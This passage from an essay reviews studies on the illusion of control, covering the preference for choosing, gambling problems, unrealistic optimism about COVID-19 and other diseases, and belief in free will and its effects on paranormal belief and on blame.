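People gave up this money partly because they overestimated their own ability. On average, they thought they picked the right shape 57 per cent of the time. Allowing for this overconfidence reduced the amounts to £2.50 in the first block and £3.53 in the second. Overconfidence therefore explains only about a fifth of what people gave up in the first block and a sixth in the second, and the rest looks like a preference for choosing.

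On average, participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about using the program. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this to mean that people knew they were losing money. But individual estimates can be far off even when the average is accurate, and people's estimates correlated only modestly with their actual performance.

A preference can't be false, so if people enjoy choosing, paying to do it is no more a mistake than paying to see a film. But enjoyment alone doesn't help people survive or reproduce, so a taste for choosing would still be an evolutionary disadvantage unless it brought other benefits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people usually know their own needs best, and that people who get a reward through their own actions learn how to get it again. On this view, the preference is a heuristic that works badly when someone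 else knows better.

In a 2014 experiment by Owens and colleagues, people could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given how likely they thought each of them was to be right, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. This preference for control reduced their expected earnings by 8 to 15 per cent.

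The feeling of control can also improve decisions. In *Up- and downsides of control*, Kaiser proposes that people put more mental effort into a task when they believe the result depends on them, but are also drawn to actions that feel controllable even when other actions would bring greater rewards. People don't always want to choose, either. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points out that they routinely give up some freedom of choice to employers and governments in return for security.

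### Do illusions of control cause gambling problems?

People can lose a great deal by gambling on outcomes they don't influence, so gambling is an obvious place to look for serious harm. Serafim, Sans and Gunnoo (2026), in *Beyond cognitive distortions*, surveyed 630 people who had gambled in the past week. Those with stronger illusions of control had more severe gambling problems, but the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.21 after the researchers allowed for how often people gambled, what they gambled on and how keen they were to give a good impression. In a fuller model, the illusion accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the differences in severity that nothing else explained. Obsessive passion for gambling had a much stronger correlation with severity (0.68), but it involves feeling unable to resist gambling, which is close to what having a gambling problem means.

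A survey taken at a single time can't show whether the illusion of control came before the gambling problem. Nicholson, Graves and colleagues (2016), in *The Temporal Relationship Between Faulty Gambling Cognitions and Gambling Severity*, followed 578 young adults in the Canadian province of Manitoba for two to three years. They measured the illusion of control with 11 statements, such as that people can learn the secrets of successful casino gambling. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6 per cent higher odds of a moderate or severe gambling problem at the end of the study. When the researchers allowed for gambling problems people already had at the start, the figure fell to 4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

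The evidence that gambling problems lead to mistaken beliefs was no better. People with gambling problems at the start had stronger illusions of control later, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for their earlier beliefs. Early problems did predict one mistaken belief, that a run of losses means a win is due. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that problems and mistaken beliefs probably reinforce each other. Only about 36 people had a moderate or severe problem at the end, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

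Nicholson and colleagues report that therapies which challenge gamblers' mistaken beliefs have helped many of them cut down, while programmes that try to prevent problems by correcting beliefs have had little success. *Feasibility, Acceptance, and Safety of Metacognitive Training for Problem and Pathological Gamblers* adds that such beliefs predict relapse and failed treatment. The illusion may therefore do more to keep people gambling than to start them off. But many young gamblers recover without treatment, and therapy may help for reasons unrelated to beliefs about control.

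### Optimism about disease

Unrealistic optimism means expecting better outcomes for oneself than for other people who face the same risk. It can affect whether people take precautions, and the wrong decision can kill them.

Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, surveyed 492 people in one Texas county and used their health and other characteristics to calculate each person's risk of severe illness. People at high risk accepted that an infection would probably make them very ill. But they rated their chance of catching the virus lower than people at low risk rated theirs, even after the researchers adjusted for job and household size. They were also less distressed than people at low risk, and more of them had recently travelled within Texas.

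They may have been right about their chance of infection if they were more careful in ways the survey missed. But during the local shelter-in-place order, they generally behaved much like everyone else, which left them with a greater chance of serious illness because an infection would have been more dangerous for them.

Gassen and colleagues also review studies of other diseases. Smokers who underestimated their own risk of lung cancer were less likely to have a plan to quit. Among people with type 2 diabetes, those more optimistic about avoiding a heart attack were more likely to smoke or have other habits that cause one. In another study, people more optimistic about heart disease had thicker artery walls, an early sign of it. These are all correlations, and someone who finds it hard to give up smoking may become optimistic in order to live with the risk.

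By contrast, the earlier study of men with HIV found that the more optimistic ones looked after their health better. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* gives "Staying healthy and active will prevent AIDS" as an example of their beliefs. This belief exaggerates their control but gives them a reason to exercise, whereas thinking "I won't get cancer" gives a smoker no such reason. Anneli Jefferson, whose criticisms Gassen and colleagues discuss, warns that optimism can make people complacent if they expect a good result whatever they do.

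An exaggerated belief in control that encourages useful actions may do less harm than optimism that doesn't depend on one's actions. But it could do great harm if it led someone to rely on exercise instead of medicine.

Gassen and colleagues suggest that modern risks make such errors worse. Heart disease can take decades to develop, and our ancestors didn't know how to prevent it, so selection could not have adjusted people's optimism to what they could do about it. Again, belief in free will has little to do with the harm, since determinists and libertarians alike can underestimate the risk of smoking, or estimate it correctly and quit.

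### Does belief in free will make people worse at finding the truth?

Even if a false belief doesn't directly lead to bad decisions, people who hold it might also hold other false beliefs. In *Free will and paranormal beliefs*, Mogi (2014) surveyed 2,076 people online in Japanese. Respondents rated how far they agreed that humans have free will and that they choose freely in everyday life, and how much they believed in reincarnation, astrology, alien visitors and psychic powers.

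People who believed more strongly in free will also believed slightly more in the paranormal. The correlations were 0.16 for free will in general and 0.12 for free will in their own everyday choices, so each belief accounted for less than 3 per cent of the differences in the other. Mogi also reports correlations of 0.87 and 0.84, but these are between averages for groups of people with the same paranormal score. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and so greatly exaggerates how well one belief predicts the other.

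Mogi, who regards free will as an illusion, thinks the two kinds of belief may have some of the same psychological causes. But every question asked how far people agreed with a statement, so part of the correlation could come from people who tend to agree with whatever they read. And even if the beliefs have a common cause, giving up a belief in free will wouldn't necessarily make anyone doubt astrology.

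In *Free Will as An Epistemically Innocent False Belief*, Fabio Tollon (2023) argues that belief in free will can help people find the truth even if that belief is false. Tollon uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's concept of epistemic innocence. A false belief is epistemically innocent if it brings a significant benefit to knowledge that no other belief available to the person would bring. One of Bortolotti's cases is the musician who believed that his partner was still faithful. His delusion may have kept him willing to talk to his doctors, who could tell him how to live with his injuries.

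Tollon's best argument for the value of believing in free will is that people give and discuss reasons because they see themselves as the source of their actions. In one study, academics rated men's applications for a laboratory job above women's, although only the applicants' gender differed. Asked to explain, they said that the men were more competent. The explanation was wrong, but once they had stated it, other people could compare the applications and challenge it. Belief in free will might also make people more confident, and so more willing to try things and learn from them.

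These benefits seem to require a sense of agency and a belief that reasons make a difference, but not the belief that one could have chosen otherwise given exactly the same past. An academic who accepts determinism can explain a decision, listen to an objection and change the decision in response.

Tollon argues that the second condition holds because people find the alternatives to free will too implausible to consider. That may be true of many people, but philosophers who reject free will have considered one, and compatibilists keep a version of the belief that doesn't conflict with determinism. Tollon can show at most that the belief is excusable for someone who can't take these views seriously. Skinner worried that the belief also does harm by stopping people from looking for causes, and nobody has measured whether this harm is larger than the belief's benefits.

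### When other people pay

A mistake that does little harm to the person who makes it can do much more to others. Akerlof and Yellen developed their theory mainly to show this. Each firm that delays changing its prices loses almost nothing, but if many firms delay, the whole economy can suffer a serious fall in output and employment.

When people assign blame, a mistaken belief about control can harm someone other than the person who holds it. Suppose a manager dismisses a trader for losses that nobody could have foreseen. If an equally good replacement is easy to find, the manager loses very little by overestimating the trader's control, but the trader loses a job. The manager is wrong about what the trader could have done to change the result, and evidence about the market could correct that mistake.

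Belief in free will might make people blame others more harshly even when they know the facts. A judge may know exactly what a thief did and what influenced him, and still think the thief deserves to suffer because nothing made him steal. If free will sceptics are right, any suffering the judge adds for that reason alone is undeserved, and the thief and his family bear all of it. The evidence that belief in free will makes people punish more is mixed, so the size of this harm is unknown.
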